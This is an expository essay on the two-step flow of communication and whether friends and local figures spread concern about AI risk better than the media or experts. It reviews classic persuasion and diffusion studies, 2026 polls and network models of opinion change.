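# Two-Step Flow and Trusted Personal Messengers in Spreading Concern about AI Risk

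## The question and the terms it needs

The two-step flow is the hypothesis that ideas spread from the mass media to opinion leaders, and from them, mostly through conversation, to people who follow the media less. Opinion leaders are people whom others in their social circle consult or follow on a given subject. Paul Lazarsfeld, Elihu Katz and their colleagues based the hypothesis on 1940s studies of Erie County, Ohio, and Decatur, Illinois. AURA Lab's *Two-Step Flow*, a teaching summary of the theory, illustrates it with a health office's announcement of vaccine guidance, which most residents don't act on until a respected neighbour who followed the coverage explains it to them.

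Some campaigners hope that concern about AI risk can spread through people's trusted personal contacts. AI risk here chiefly means the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction, though polls often mix in present harms such as job losses and fake videos. The hope rests on an empirical claim, which may not be true, that friends, relatives and local figures persuade people about AI risk more effectively than the media, experts or the leaders of AI companies do. The claim has some support, because people tend to trust those they know and to suspect those who profit from AI. But most people's friends know little about AI, and a claim as strange as human extinction may need an authority behind it.

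"More effectively" can mean two things, which can lead to opposite answers. It can mean a larger effect per contact, such as whether an hour with a friend shifts a listener further than an hour with an expert on television. It can also mean a larger total effect across a whole campaign, which is the number of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each. A video with a million viewers that changes one mind in a thousand changes a thousand minds. Conversations that change one mind in ten need ten thousand listeners to match it.

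The messengers also differ in their tie to the listener. A personal messenger, such as a sister or colleague, talks to people who already know them. A local figure is known in a community through a role, such as doctor, pastor, teacher or weather presenter. Online creators have followers who feel they know them without having met them, which psychologists call a parasocial tie. Experts and company leaders mostly speak to strangers. Any of these messengers may or may not be an opinion leader, because opinion leadership requires no office or fame and applies only to a given subject. For example, a family may trust a nephew who works in software on AI, even if the town's doctor has no influence on that subject.

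### Expertise, honesty and an experiment at Yale

Source credibility is a listener's judgement of how expert and how honest a speaker is. A Macmillan psychology textbook defines a credible source as someone both expert and trustworthy. In talk about AI, speakers often have one quality without the other. A friend may seem honest, having nothing to sell, but not very expert. The head of an AI company knows the technology but has a large financial interest in what the public thinks of it.

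Distrust of company leaders as a group does not determine how people will receive a particular statement from one of them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of American adults had little or no trust in these leaders. But in a Politico survey from the same month, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Perhaps people find a warning about the speaker's own product more credible because it goes against the speaker's interest.

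Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested how an article's named source affects its influence on readers. They gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed subjects, including whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine and whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Each article's text stayed the same, but the name at the end varied. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Five days earlier, in what the students took for a general opinion survey, 93.7% had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Every booklet included two trusted and two distrusted sources, so students who were suspicious of everything counted on both sides of the comparison.

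The students learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, answering 81.5% and 84.0% of factual questions correctly, a difference that chance could easily produce. But trusted sources changed their opinions more. The net share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position (moves towards it minus moves away) was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Most of that gap came from two subjects, submarines and a steel shortage. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, 16.7% against 12.9%, though with about thirty readers on each side, that reversal may be noise.

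The advantage of a trusted name also faded. Hovland and Weiss questioned the class again four weeks later and concluded that students had at first discounted what the distrusted sources wrote, then lost track of who wrote it and accepted more of it. Measuring belief minutes after a message may therefore overstate how much the messenger matters in the long run.

The experiment did not separate trustworthiness from expertise. The students rated the sources only on trustworthiness, but the paired sources also differed in expertise. Oppenheimer was a leading physicist, while *Pravda* was no authority on submarine engineering. The results therefore cannot show how a trusted friend without expertise would compare with a knowledgeable speaker whom the audience distrusts. The analysis of opinion change also rests on only 61 students, each of whom read four articles.

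### From trusting a source to acting on its message

Trust, learning and opinion did not go together even in a single classroom, and a campaign can fail at more points. If a pastor speaks about AI risk on a Sunday, a parishioner may trust the pastor but daydream through the message. If she takes it in, she may not believe it. If she believes it, she may still rank it well below rent and health care. Even if she gives it high priority, she may not write to a legislator, change her vote or mention it to anyone. Trusting, noticing, believing, giving priority and acting are five separate outcomes, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the next.

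A trust rating, a survey answer about how much a respondent trusts some type of source, covers only the first of these, and sometimes not even the relevant kind of trust. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), written for the polling firm Morning Consult, found that Americans trust friends and relatives more than they trust AI companies to use AI responsibly. But someone can trust a brother to use a chatbot sensibly and still ignore his views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

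Some messengers may also be better at getting attention and others at persuading. The Yale students read every article because the lecturer told them to, so a source's name could not affect whether they noticed the message. Outside a classroom, getting a message noticed may be most of what a friend contributes, since people open a link from a friend that they would have scrolled past in a news feed. The friend then got them to watch the linked video, even if the expert in it convinced them.

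### Why persuasion needs a comparison group

A survey might find that people who discuss AI with their friends are more worried about it than people who do not. This would not show that the friends caused the worry, because people who are already worried may start such conversations. Friends also tend to resemble each other before they ever discuss AI, a tendency that sociologists call homophily, so two friends who read the same newspapers may have become worried separately. Asking people what changed their minds helps little, since few can say reliably.

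Random assignment deals with these problems. A researcher in effect tosses a coin to decide who receives a message and who does not. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including politics, education, anxiety and friends. If the group that received the message later worries more, the message is the most likely cause. The difference between the groups is the persuasion effect, the change in belief, concern or behaviour that a message produces.

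To compare messengers, a researcher must keep the message the same, randomly assign who delivers it, and include a control group that hears nothing. Without the control group, a trial could show that friends outperform experts but not whether either changed anyone's views. Researchers can't assign a stranger to be someone's friend, but they can randomly choose which people to ask to talk to their friends, then measure the friends' views. This design shows whether the conversations work, but it doesn't by itself show that an expert would have done worse.

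### How worried people already are

What a messenger can add depends on what listeners already think, and polls on this seem to conflict. In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned about a threat from AI to human survival. In May, Laughlin reported that only 20% saw a real risk that AI companies' products would end civilisation. Two other polls fall between them: the Politico survey and a poll of registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, which Jain (2026) presented in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

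| Source | When | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
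| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Laughlin | 6 May 2026 | "There is a real risk their products will cause the end of human civilization" | 20% agree |

Much of the gap between 73% and 20% comes from the wording. Quinnipiac's respondents said how they felt about something that *could potentially* happen, and a person who puts the chance at one in fifty can sincerely be concerned. Morning Consult's respondents had to endorse a factual claim about American AI companies' products. That claim was also one of sixteen criticisms in a list, and even the most widely endorsed, on misinformation, drew only 39%.

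Another item from the same list suggests how much the format lowered agreement. Only 31% agreed that AI companies "generally are moving too fast". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by the AP-NORC research centre that asked about this in a standalone question, and 64% said that AI was developing too quickly. If the list format halved agreement with such a mild complaint, it probably had a similar effect on the one about civilisation.

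Events may also account for part of the difference. Between May and September, the public heard warnings about rogue AI agents, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. But general unease seems to have changed little. The share of adults who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, barely changed since Quinnipiac's poll in March. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. Both questions are about daily life, so fear for human survival could have risen without changing the answers.

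The polls suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of Americans consider an AI catastrophe likely or a serious risk, and that a clear majority worry about it at least somewhat. The kind of harm they picture is less certain. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

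Concern on this scale has not made AI a leading issue for voters. In the poll that Jain presented, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Public demand looks much stronger when respondents don't have to choose between AI and other issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and 71% of voters in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI. The top-two ranking dates from June, before the autumn's warnings, and may have changed since.

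A messenger who warns that AI might be dangerous will therefore tell most Americans something they already suspect. There is more room to raise the issue's priority and prompt action, and a personal messenger could plausibly matter more there than for first awareness. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives. A friend knows the listener's life and can relate the danger to it. Whether this would raise the issue's priority or prompt action is conjecture, and Yank-Jacobs feared that only a crisis would make the issue salient, in which case no messenger will achieve much before the crisis.

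Concern about AI does not always lead to action. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job, then brought up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the interview, which appears in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A friend could hardly make Theusch more aware of the danger, but might persuade him that there is something he can do. A trial that measured only his level of concern would not detect that change.

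## The panel and network studies behind the two-step flow

The two-step flow comes from a study of the 1940 American presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, who reported the study in *The People's Choice* (1944), wanted to know how press and radio coverage of the campaign affected voters. They did not design the study to trace who talked to whom, which limited what they could conclude once conversation began to look important.

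### Erie County, 1940

In May 1940 interviewers called at every fourth house in Erie County, Ohio, a farming and industrial county of about 43,000 people. From some 3,000 residents the researchers drew four matched groups of 600. They interviewed one group, the panel, every month from May to November, seven times in all, to see when each voter made a choice or changed it. They interviewed each of the other groups only once more, to check whether repeated questioning was altering the panel's answers. It made little difference, according to Lowery and De Fleur in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. These groups were controls only for the interviewing. Because the campaign reached the whole county, the study had no comparison group for the effect of newspapers, radio or friends.

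Only about 8% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, and about half had settled on a party by May, before either party had nominated a candidate. Wealth, religion and living in town or country predicted most votes. Willkie won 74% of people whose background leaned most strongly Republican, such as rich Protestant farmers, and Roosevelt won 83% of those whose background leaned most strongly Democratic, such as Catholic labourers in the county's main city. The campaign turned such a leaning into a firm choice for about 14% of the people studied.

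The 8% conversion rate became standard evidence that the media convert few people, but it is equally evidence that friends convert few. It includes everyone converted over six months, whether by newspapers, radio, spouses or workmates. Any of these may also have kept wavering voters loyal, an effect the rate doesn't measure.

The interviewers identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked their advice on a political question. Anyone who answered yes to either question was counted as an opinion leader. Nobody checked their answers with the people they had supposedly convinced or advised. Leaders came from every social level, and they reported reading and hearing more about the campaign than other voters did. *Erie County Study, 1940* (2006), the archive's record of the data, lists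 questions on the influence of family, friends, the news media and political rallies. Voters who decided late or changed their minds were especially likely to mention other people.

The researchers combined these findings into the two-step flow only after they had collected the data. Katz (2022), in *His Master's Voice*, recalled that the idea began as a suspicion that everyday opinion leaders followed political messages in the media more closely than the people they influenced. Gitlin (1978), in *Media Sociology*, a long attack on this line of research, pointed out that the hypothesis appears in the book only as an afterthought near the end. The data that suggested the hypothesis could not also test it, and they were poorly suited to testing it anyway, because a random sample of a county seldom contains both an opinion leader and that leader's followers.

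### Decatur, 1945

In his next study, Lazarsfeld looked for the missing pairs. Macfadden Publications paid $20,000 for it. Kollár (2015), in *Decatur*, traces the company's interest to *True Story*, its magazine for working-class women, whose low incomes made them unattractive to advertisers. If some readers were opinion leaders whom their neighbours copied, an advertisement there would reach more people than the magazine's circulation suggested. The company's only condition was that the researchers study women. Because it stood to gain from evidence of personal influence, the way the researchers counted that influence deserves a close look.

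The researchers compared midwestern cities on 36 social indicators and picked Decatur, Illinois, as the most typical. In June, August and December 1945, interviewers working under the sociologist C. Wright Mills questioned 718 women there about household shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. They asked, for example, whether a woman had recently tried a new brand of coffee, changed her hairdo or changed her opinion on an issue in the news, and who had influenced her. They then tracked down the people she named and asked them about the same conversation. A woman counted as an opinion leader on a subject if she said in both interviews that someone had recently asked her advice on it. Saying so once was enough if she also thought people consulted her more than they consulted other women.

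Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results ten years later in *Personal Influence* (1955). Leaders differed by subject, and being a leader on one gave a woman no general authority on the others. Social status made little difference on shopping, where 27% of high-status women and 21% of low-status women were leaders. Experience of running a household mattered more. Of married women under 45 with two or more children, 38% were shopping leaders, compared with 16% of older wives and 20% of young single women. Women with many friends and club memberships were two and a half times as likely to lead as the least sociable. Young single women led on fashion and films. Leaders on public affairs more often had high status, and many of the people women named on that subject were men.

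Shopping advice mostly passed between people of the same status. This was true for two thirds of the 66 shopping leaders whose followers' status the researchers could determine, perhaps because women wanted advice from someone with a similar budget. If concern about AI spreads in the same way, campaigners would have to find out whom people ask about AI specifically.

The follow-up interviews improved on Erie County because they checked one person's memory against another's. Gitlin reports that 71% of the people named as influencers on shopping agreed that they had given the advice, as did 61% on fashion. The evidence was weakest on public affairs, the subject closest to AI risk, where only 37% of the named influencers and 38% of the people named as having taken advice confirmed it. Katz and Lazarsfeld suggested that the men who dominated political advice may have been poor informants. People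 may also forget a passing remark about the news sooner than a recommendation that changed what they bought.

### What Katz thought the studies had shown by 1957

Katz reviewed this research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and concluded that it largely supported the hypothesis and considerably refined it. The studies agreed that opinion leaders and their followers tended to belong to the same groups and resemble each other, and that leaders paid more attention than followers to the media that covered their subject. They also agreed that people who had changed their minds tended to credit a conversation more than a broadcast or an article.

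Much of the original hypothesis remained unproven. None of the studies followed a particular message from a newspaper through an opinion leader to that leader's followers. Leaders' heavier use of the media made such a path plausible, but Katz noted that most leaders seemed to get their views more from other people than from the media. Katz and Lazarsfeld had already suspected that chains of influence were longer in public affairs than in fashion. Later researchers therefore described a multi-step flow, in which leaders also influence one another and, as AURA Lab notes, audiences go to the media directly. This version fits the evidence better but is harder to refute, since it allows almost any mixture of media use and conversation.

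### Doctors and a new antibiotic

*Medical Innovation* (1966), the full report of a study by James Coleman, Katz and Herbert Menzel, describes how tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953, spread among doctors in four small Illinois cities. Interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three whose advice they sought. To avoid relying on people's unreliable memories, the researchers used prescription records to find when each of 125 general practitioners first used the drug. Doctors with more ties to colleagues tended to adopt it sooner, and the researchers concluded that adoption had spread from doctor to doctor, a process sociologists call social contagion.

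Marketing was another influence, and it reached all of these doctors at the same time. Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, about two a week, on top of journal advertisements and visits from salesmen. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) collected data on the advertising and reanalysed the adoptions in *Medical Innovation Revisited*.

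They estimated the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed the drug would do so in a given month. In simplified form, their model is

P(doctor *i* adopts in month *t*) = F(*a* · *x* + *b* · *S*)

Here *x* stands for the doctor's own characteristics, such as age and the number of journals received, and a term for the summer months, when infections are rarer. *S* is the share of the doctor's contacts who had adopted by the previous month, and F converts the total into a probability. If *b* is above zero, doctors are more likely to adopt when more of their contacts have. Van den Bulte and Lilien then added advertising to *x*. They assumed its effect lingers, so they calculated each month's stock of advertising as that month's pages plus three quarters of the previous month's stock.

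Without advertising in the model, contagion appeared under all four measures tried. Two counted colleagues with direct ties to a doctor, and two counted colleagues who held a similar position in the network and might be rivals. A doctor whose contacts had all adopted had two to three times the odds of adopting in a given month as a doctor whose contacts had not. With advertising included, *b* ranged from −0.44 to 0.53, and none of the four estimates differed reliably from zero. A model with advertising and no contacts fitted the data about as well as one with both. The rise in Lederle's advertising stock from zero to its peak was associated with odds of adoption about three and a half times as high.

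This is stronger evidence against contagion than for advertising. The advertising measure was the same for all doctors in a given month, so another influence that grew over the same period might have fitted the data equally well. But in any given month, doctors with many adopting contacts were no more likely to adopt than doctors with few, and two earlier reanalyses had reached similar conclusions. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledged that their model did not separate hearing about the drug from deciding that it was good. If doctors heard about the drug mostly through advertising but were partly persuaded by colleagues, the model could have missed the colleagues' influence.

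Doctors also had little reason to consult each other about tetracycline. It closely resembled drugs they already used, cost the same and had fewer side effects, and they could see within days whether it worked. The risk of an AI catastrophe is unfamiliar and disputed, and nobody can check it with a quick trial, so people may rely more on others' judgement. The reanalysis did not settle the matter even for doctors. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar et al., 2011), which Van den Bulte co-wrote, found contagion in the adoption of a newer drug after controlling for marketing. Its strength depended on whether the receiving doctors saw themselves as opinion leaders and on how heavily their contacts prescribed the drug.

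### Hearing the news and being persuaded by it

The doctors' own accounts help to distinguish the flow of information from the flow of influence, which the phrase "two-step flow" conflates. The first is how people learn that something exists or has happened, and the second is what leads them to believe it or act on it. Coleman and his colleagues asked doctors who had adopted tetracycline to list their sources in order, and Van den Bulte and Lilien reprinted the results.

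| Source of information on tetracycline | First | In between | Last before adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company salesmen | 52% | 27% | 5% |
| Direct mail | 22% | 16% | 14% |
| Journal articles | 6% | 21% | 21% |
| Drug companies' periodicals | 3% | 11% | 21% |
| Colleagues | 10% | 15% | 28% |

Doctors usually first heard about the drug from salesmen, and their most common last source before adopting it was a colleague. The last source was not necessarily the most influential, however. When doctors said which source had influenced them most, 38% chose salesmen, 23% journal articles and 20% colleagues. The order in which doctors heard from these sources therefore doesn't show that a campaign should use the media to announce an idea and then friends to persuade people of it.

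News-diffusion studies, which ask people how they first heard of a major event, produced a well-known objection to the two-step flow. In 1960 Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson reported on three stories, including President Eisenhower's stroke and the launch of the first American satellite, and found that most people had learned of them directly from the media. But when President Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, about half of Americans first heard of it from another person, because the news was so shocking that people stopped strangers to pass it on.

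These results refute the idea that news usually needs an opinion leader to reach the public. They don't settle how influence spreads, because surveys about where people first heard of an event don't record whose interpretation they accepted. Someone may learn from television that a famous scientist fears AI, then decide whether to take that fear seriously while talking with a sister.

When friends do pass information on, they change it. Hoeken and Strick (2021), in *What People Tell Other People About New Technologies*, review experiments that work like the game of telephone. In one, 15 chains of about ten people passed along the benefits and risks of an antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and the share of negative statements grew. In another, on nuclear energy and food additives, the negative share also grew, more so for nuclear energy, which people dread.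 Giving the sixth person in a chain the original documents did not undo the distortion.

In one of their own experiments, Hoeken and Strick had 223 people, mostly students, read about a way of making food last longer. The listed benefits and risks stayed the same, but the method was either gamma radiation, which people disliked, or high-pressure pasteurisation, which they liked. The information came either from the Dutch food safety authority or from Nestlé, which people trusted less. Both the method and the source affected what participants said they would tell a friend. A warning about AI might therefore become more alarming and lose some of its supporting reasons by the time it reaches a friend of a friend. That could raise concern while leaving the listener less able to judge the claim or know what to do about it.

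### Gitlin's critique

Gitlin also disputed the two-step account of how influence flows. His main evidence came from the Decatur study itself, in which 58% of the women's changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact they could remember. He argued that Katz and Lazarsfeld passed over this result because they treated choosing a coffee and judging foreign policy as the same kind of decision, so strong results on shopping and fashion made up for weak ones on politics. He added that most attempts to replicate the two-step flow over the next twenty years had contradicted or severely qualified it.

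The 58% of changes in which a woman remembered no personal contact damages the hypothesis, though less than Gitlin claimed. Women did remember a contact in the other 42%, a large share for ordinary conversation. Some who remembered none may have forgotten a conversation, and the absence of one does not show that a newspaper or radio programme changed their minds. The 58% still contradicts the strong version of the hypothesis, in which most political influence passes through opinion leaders.

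Gitlin also argued that the method could not detect the media's greatest power. Katz and Lazarsfeld looked for changes of mind over a few weeks on issues already in the news. If the media decide which issues people think about, or keep an opinion steady for years, a study like this records no change and therefore no media influence. The Decatur interviewers even identified general experts on public affairs by asking who kept up with the news. Gitlin compared this to studying how streets affect deaths during a flood, when a street only carries the water. Katz and Lazarsfeld had partly answered this criticism in their footnotes, where they warned that the media's long-term effects might be much larger than the short-term ones they measured. They also noted that the fieldwork came before most households had television. Later users of the theory often left out these caveats.

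In a concession that bears more directly on AI, Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld's who became head of research at CBS, argued that the media are very effective at creating opinions on new issues. On such issues, he said, nobody has a view to defend and opinion leaders are not yet ready to lead. He guessed that fewer than 2% of Americans knew Fidel Castro's name a few months before Castro took power, yet within a year most had an opinion of him, which they could have got only from the media.

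By this reasoning, personal messengers should matter more once an issue is familiar. The 2026 polls suggest that AI risk in general is already familiar, since most Americans express some concern about it. A new kind of incident or a proposed treaty may not be, and the first television reports could shape opinion on it before people's better-informed friends have formed a view.

### The one-step flow and its limits

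Bennett and Manheim (2006) argued in *The One-Step Flow of Communication* that the United States had moved away from the society Lazarsfeld studied. Campaigns could now use data to aim messages at individuals, with no need for a neighbour to adapt them. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) tied the two-step model to a society in which many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service clubs, where they met regularly and discussed what they had heard. On this view, a campaign on AI risk could send one advertisement to worried parents and another to truck drivers, doing some of the adapting that an opinion leader once did.

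Targeting makes messages easier to deliver, but a targeted advertisement still comes from a stranger. People also pass on targeted and online messages. *Getting The Message Out* (2008) examined signs that the internet had set off two-step flows in a British general election, in which internet users passed on what they read. If so, the paper argues, studies that counted only direct users had underestimated the internet's effect. *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model* (2024) used retweets of news links to describe a mixed pattern, in which people get stories from the original source, from influential accounts or from each other. However, retweets only show how information spreads, since a person can share an article without believing it.

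Bennett and Manheim's claim about opinion leaders challenges the two-step flow more than their claim about technology does. They argued that these leaders increasingly reinforce opinions people already hold and seldom give them a new way to see an issue. Changes in the media may have the same result. Ognyanova (2017), in *Rebooting Mass Communication*, describes scholars' predictions that personalised news would split mass audiences into small, like-minded groups. Friends in such a group would have little new to tell each other.

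If that is right, friends will rarely convert someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense, though they could strengthen a concern someone already has. Gitlin made a similar point when he criticised researchers for treating reinforcement as a minor effect, since a firmer opinion is more likely to lead to action. Neither argument includes a measurement of how much a friend's encouragement adds.

### What interviews and network maps can establish

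Interviews and network maps can show how often people discuss a subject, whom they ask for advice, whether opinion leaders follow the news more closely and whether influence runs between equals. This helps a campaign find possible messengers, but later network models by Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds suggested that a person who attracts many questions may not start a large cascade of opinion.

The same methods are much weaker at showing that a conversation changed someone's mind. The low confirmation rates from Decatur mean that two people often could not agree that any influence had taken place. Panels help by recording views before and after a conversation, so researchers need not rely on people's memories of having changed. Network maps help by identifying both parties. But neither removes the problem of homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other. In Erie County,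 wealth, religion and place of residence predicted most votes without any information about whom a voter had talked to. When two similar friends reach the same view separately, the one who reaches it later will look like a follower.

People can also seem to influence each other when they are responding to the same event. Van den Bulte and Lilien use an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. An observer who could not see the rain might think they were copying each other. In the Illinois cities, the shared influence was Lederle's marketing. In the autumn of 2026, it would be news coverage of rogue AI agents and of company leaders calling for a slowdown. An interviewer could ask each person what they had seen in the news but might still miss some shared influences, which is why later researchers turned to randomised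 trials.

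## What models of social networks say about opinion leaders

Interviewers look for influence after the fact, whereas modellers start with a rule for how one person's opinion affects another's, apply it to a simulated network, and calculate how opinions change across the whole population. A model can show whether a claim about society, such as that opinion leaders drive large changes of opinion, follows from a claim about individuals, such as that some people influence their friends more than others do. It can't show that real people follow the rule.

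### Trust as a weight

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model in 1974 of how committee members with different estimates might reach a shared one. Economists now use it as a simple account of how opinions move through a network. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is person j's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it, which represents i's trust in j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round.

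Suppose Maria's concern about AI risk is 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. She gives a weight of 0.5 to her own view, 0.4 to a friend whose concern is 30, and 0.1 to an expert whose concern is 90. Her new level is 10 + 12 + 9 = 31.

In this model, a speaker's influence is trust multiplied by difference of opinion. Maria trusts the friend four times as much as the expert, but of the 11 points she moved, the friend accounts for 4, or 0.4 × (30 − 20), and the expert for 7, or 0.1 × (90 − 20). The friend would need a concern of 37.5 to match the expert. Friends tend to resemble each other, so the people Maria trusts most will often hold opinions too close to hers to move her much, and a trust survey doesn't measure that difference of opinion.

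Influence also runs in both directions. If the friend gives 0.6 to her own view and 0.4 to Maria's, her concern falls from 30 to 26 in the same round. A campaign that sends mildly worried people to talk to unworried friends could leave the people it sends less worried than before.

The expert's advantage depends on Maria listening to someone whose view is so far from her own. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes a variant in which people average only the opinions near their own. If Maria ignored anyone more than 50 points away and gave the remaining opinions equal weight, the expert would have no effect and Maria would move to 25. For AI risk, much therefore depends on whether an expert's alarming claim sways listeners strongly or strikes them as too strange to consider, which the algebra can't determine.

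Over many rounds, the original model usually produces a consensus, and it always does if everyone listens to everyone else at least indirectly and at least one person gives some weight to their own view. Each person's influence on the consensus depends on who listens to them, and on who listens to those listeners. Maria and her friend would both eventually reach 90 if they kept talking and the expert never changed her mind, even though Maria gives the expert a weight of only 0.1. Real disagreements about technology can last for decades, so the model is a better guide to the effect of a few conversations than to where public opinion ends up.

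Another variant in Wolitzky's notes fits new subjects, on which most people have no opinion yet. People adopt the first opinion that reaches them and start averaging only afterwards. Those who speak first gain extra influence, in proportion to how many people they reach before anyone else does. This is close to Klapper's argument that the media have most power over new issues, except that here a well-placed friend could also be the first to reach someone.

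### Hearing one story from several friends

Averaging treats each opinion as new information, but friends often get their opinions from the same place. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system recently escaped its operators' control. Three friends tell her that it did, and she considers each report twice as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, each one doubles the odds, which rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. If all three friends read the same article and know nothing more, their reports count as one, and the odds should rise only to 2:9, or 18%.

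DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, called this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, people keep averaging in later rounds as though everything they heard were new, so someone's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. The model also predicts that opinions on many separate issues will settle along a single left-right line. If that happened to AI risk, people's views on it would come to follow their politics.

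*An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) tested the model on 144 students in Barcelona. Groups of four tried to estimate a hidden number. Each student received one private clue, a number close to the hidden one, and then exchanged estimates with certain other members for 16 rounds. Everyone could see a map of who sent estimates to whom. Students earned money for accurate estimates, and the best possible estimate gave all four clues equal weight.

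In groups where everyone sent estimates to two people and received them from two, the clues carried roughly equal weight. In a lopsided network, the model predicted weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%, and the students' estimates implied 36%, 7%, 22% and 34%. The third and fourth students each sent estimates to two people, but the fourth had much more influence because one of the fourth student's recipients was the student everyone listened to.

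An earlier experiment by another team found that listening to many people also made a person more influential. Brandts and colleagues repeated it with the same lopsided network but their own procedure, and persuasion bias again fitted the results better. The groups moved towards agreement but never fully reached it. Guessing numbers is also very different from judging AI risk. The bias may be worse outside the laboratory, because the students could see the map of the network, whereas Maria seldom knows which of her friends read the same article.

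Repetition can also distort people's sense of how many others agree. In experiments by Kim Weaver and her colleagues, repeating an opinion made it more familiar, and people took that familiarity as a sign of wide support in the group (reported by AAAS, 2007). The effect was strongest among people who knew nothing beforehand about the group's views.

Concern that spreads this way may be correct, but the number of people who share it is weak evidence that it is. In DeGroot's model, a large crowd arrives at the truth when its members start with independent, unbiased estimates and no individual keeps a large share of the influence. If a thousand people take their view from one article that overstates the danger by 20 points, averaging their opinions does not remove the error. Likewise, friends who repeat an AI company's statement that its product is safe add no evidence that it is. A messenger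 can reduce the problem by naming the source, so that a listener who comes across the same article again can count it only once.

### Do influential people start large cascades?

DeGroot's model represents concern as a matter of degree. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, modelled yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to signing a petition or joining a campaign. They wanted to know whether people with unusual influence over those around them also cause large changes across a society. The two-step flow theory assumes that such people do, but it gives no mechanism for influence to spread beyond the second step.

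The paper's basic simulation has 10,000 people. Each person influences a certain number of others, chosen at random, and the influentials are the 10% who influence the most. Influence can pass in either direction and through any number of people. Each person adopts an idea once the fraction of the people influencing them who have adopted it reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.18, the average in the paper's main example, someone influenced by five people needs one of them to adopt, since one fifth is more than 0.18, and someone influenced by six needs two.

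Each run begins with one person adopting the idea and follows the chain of adoptions, or cascade, until it stops. The researchers repeat this with new random networks and count a cascade as large if it reaches more than 1,000 people.

Large cascades depend on people who will adopt an idea once one of their contacts has. If enough of these people have ties to one another, the idea can spread through them across the whole network. More resistant people, now surrounded by adopters, then follow. Almost nobody can start a large cascade in a very sparse network, where the idea soon runs out of ties to spread along, or in a very dense one, where most people heed so many others that one adopter cannot move them. Between these extremes, almost anyone can. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends on wind and dry fuel much more than on the spark.

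Influentials started larger cascades on average, but seldom in proportion to their direct influence. When the average person influenced three others, influentials influenced about six, yet their cascades were barely larger than average. They did much better near the edges of the range in which large cascades were possible. The early adopters who kept a cascade going were usually not influentials. Under the threshold rule, people who influence many others are also influenced by many others, so a single adopter rarely persuades them.

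That last result comes largely from one assumption, and the researchers also tested the model without it. Under a rule borrowed from models of epidemics, each contact has its own chance of passing on the idea, so well-connected people adopt it more easily. Influentials still had less of an advantage than their direct influence would suggest. The researchers also tried networks with a few extremely influential people, one of whom influenced 119 others when the average was three. In some very sparse networks of this kind, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size while directly influencing about six times as many people as average. Dividing the network into groups, like those found in real friendships, generally reduced the influentials' advantage.

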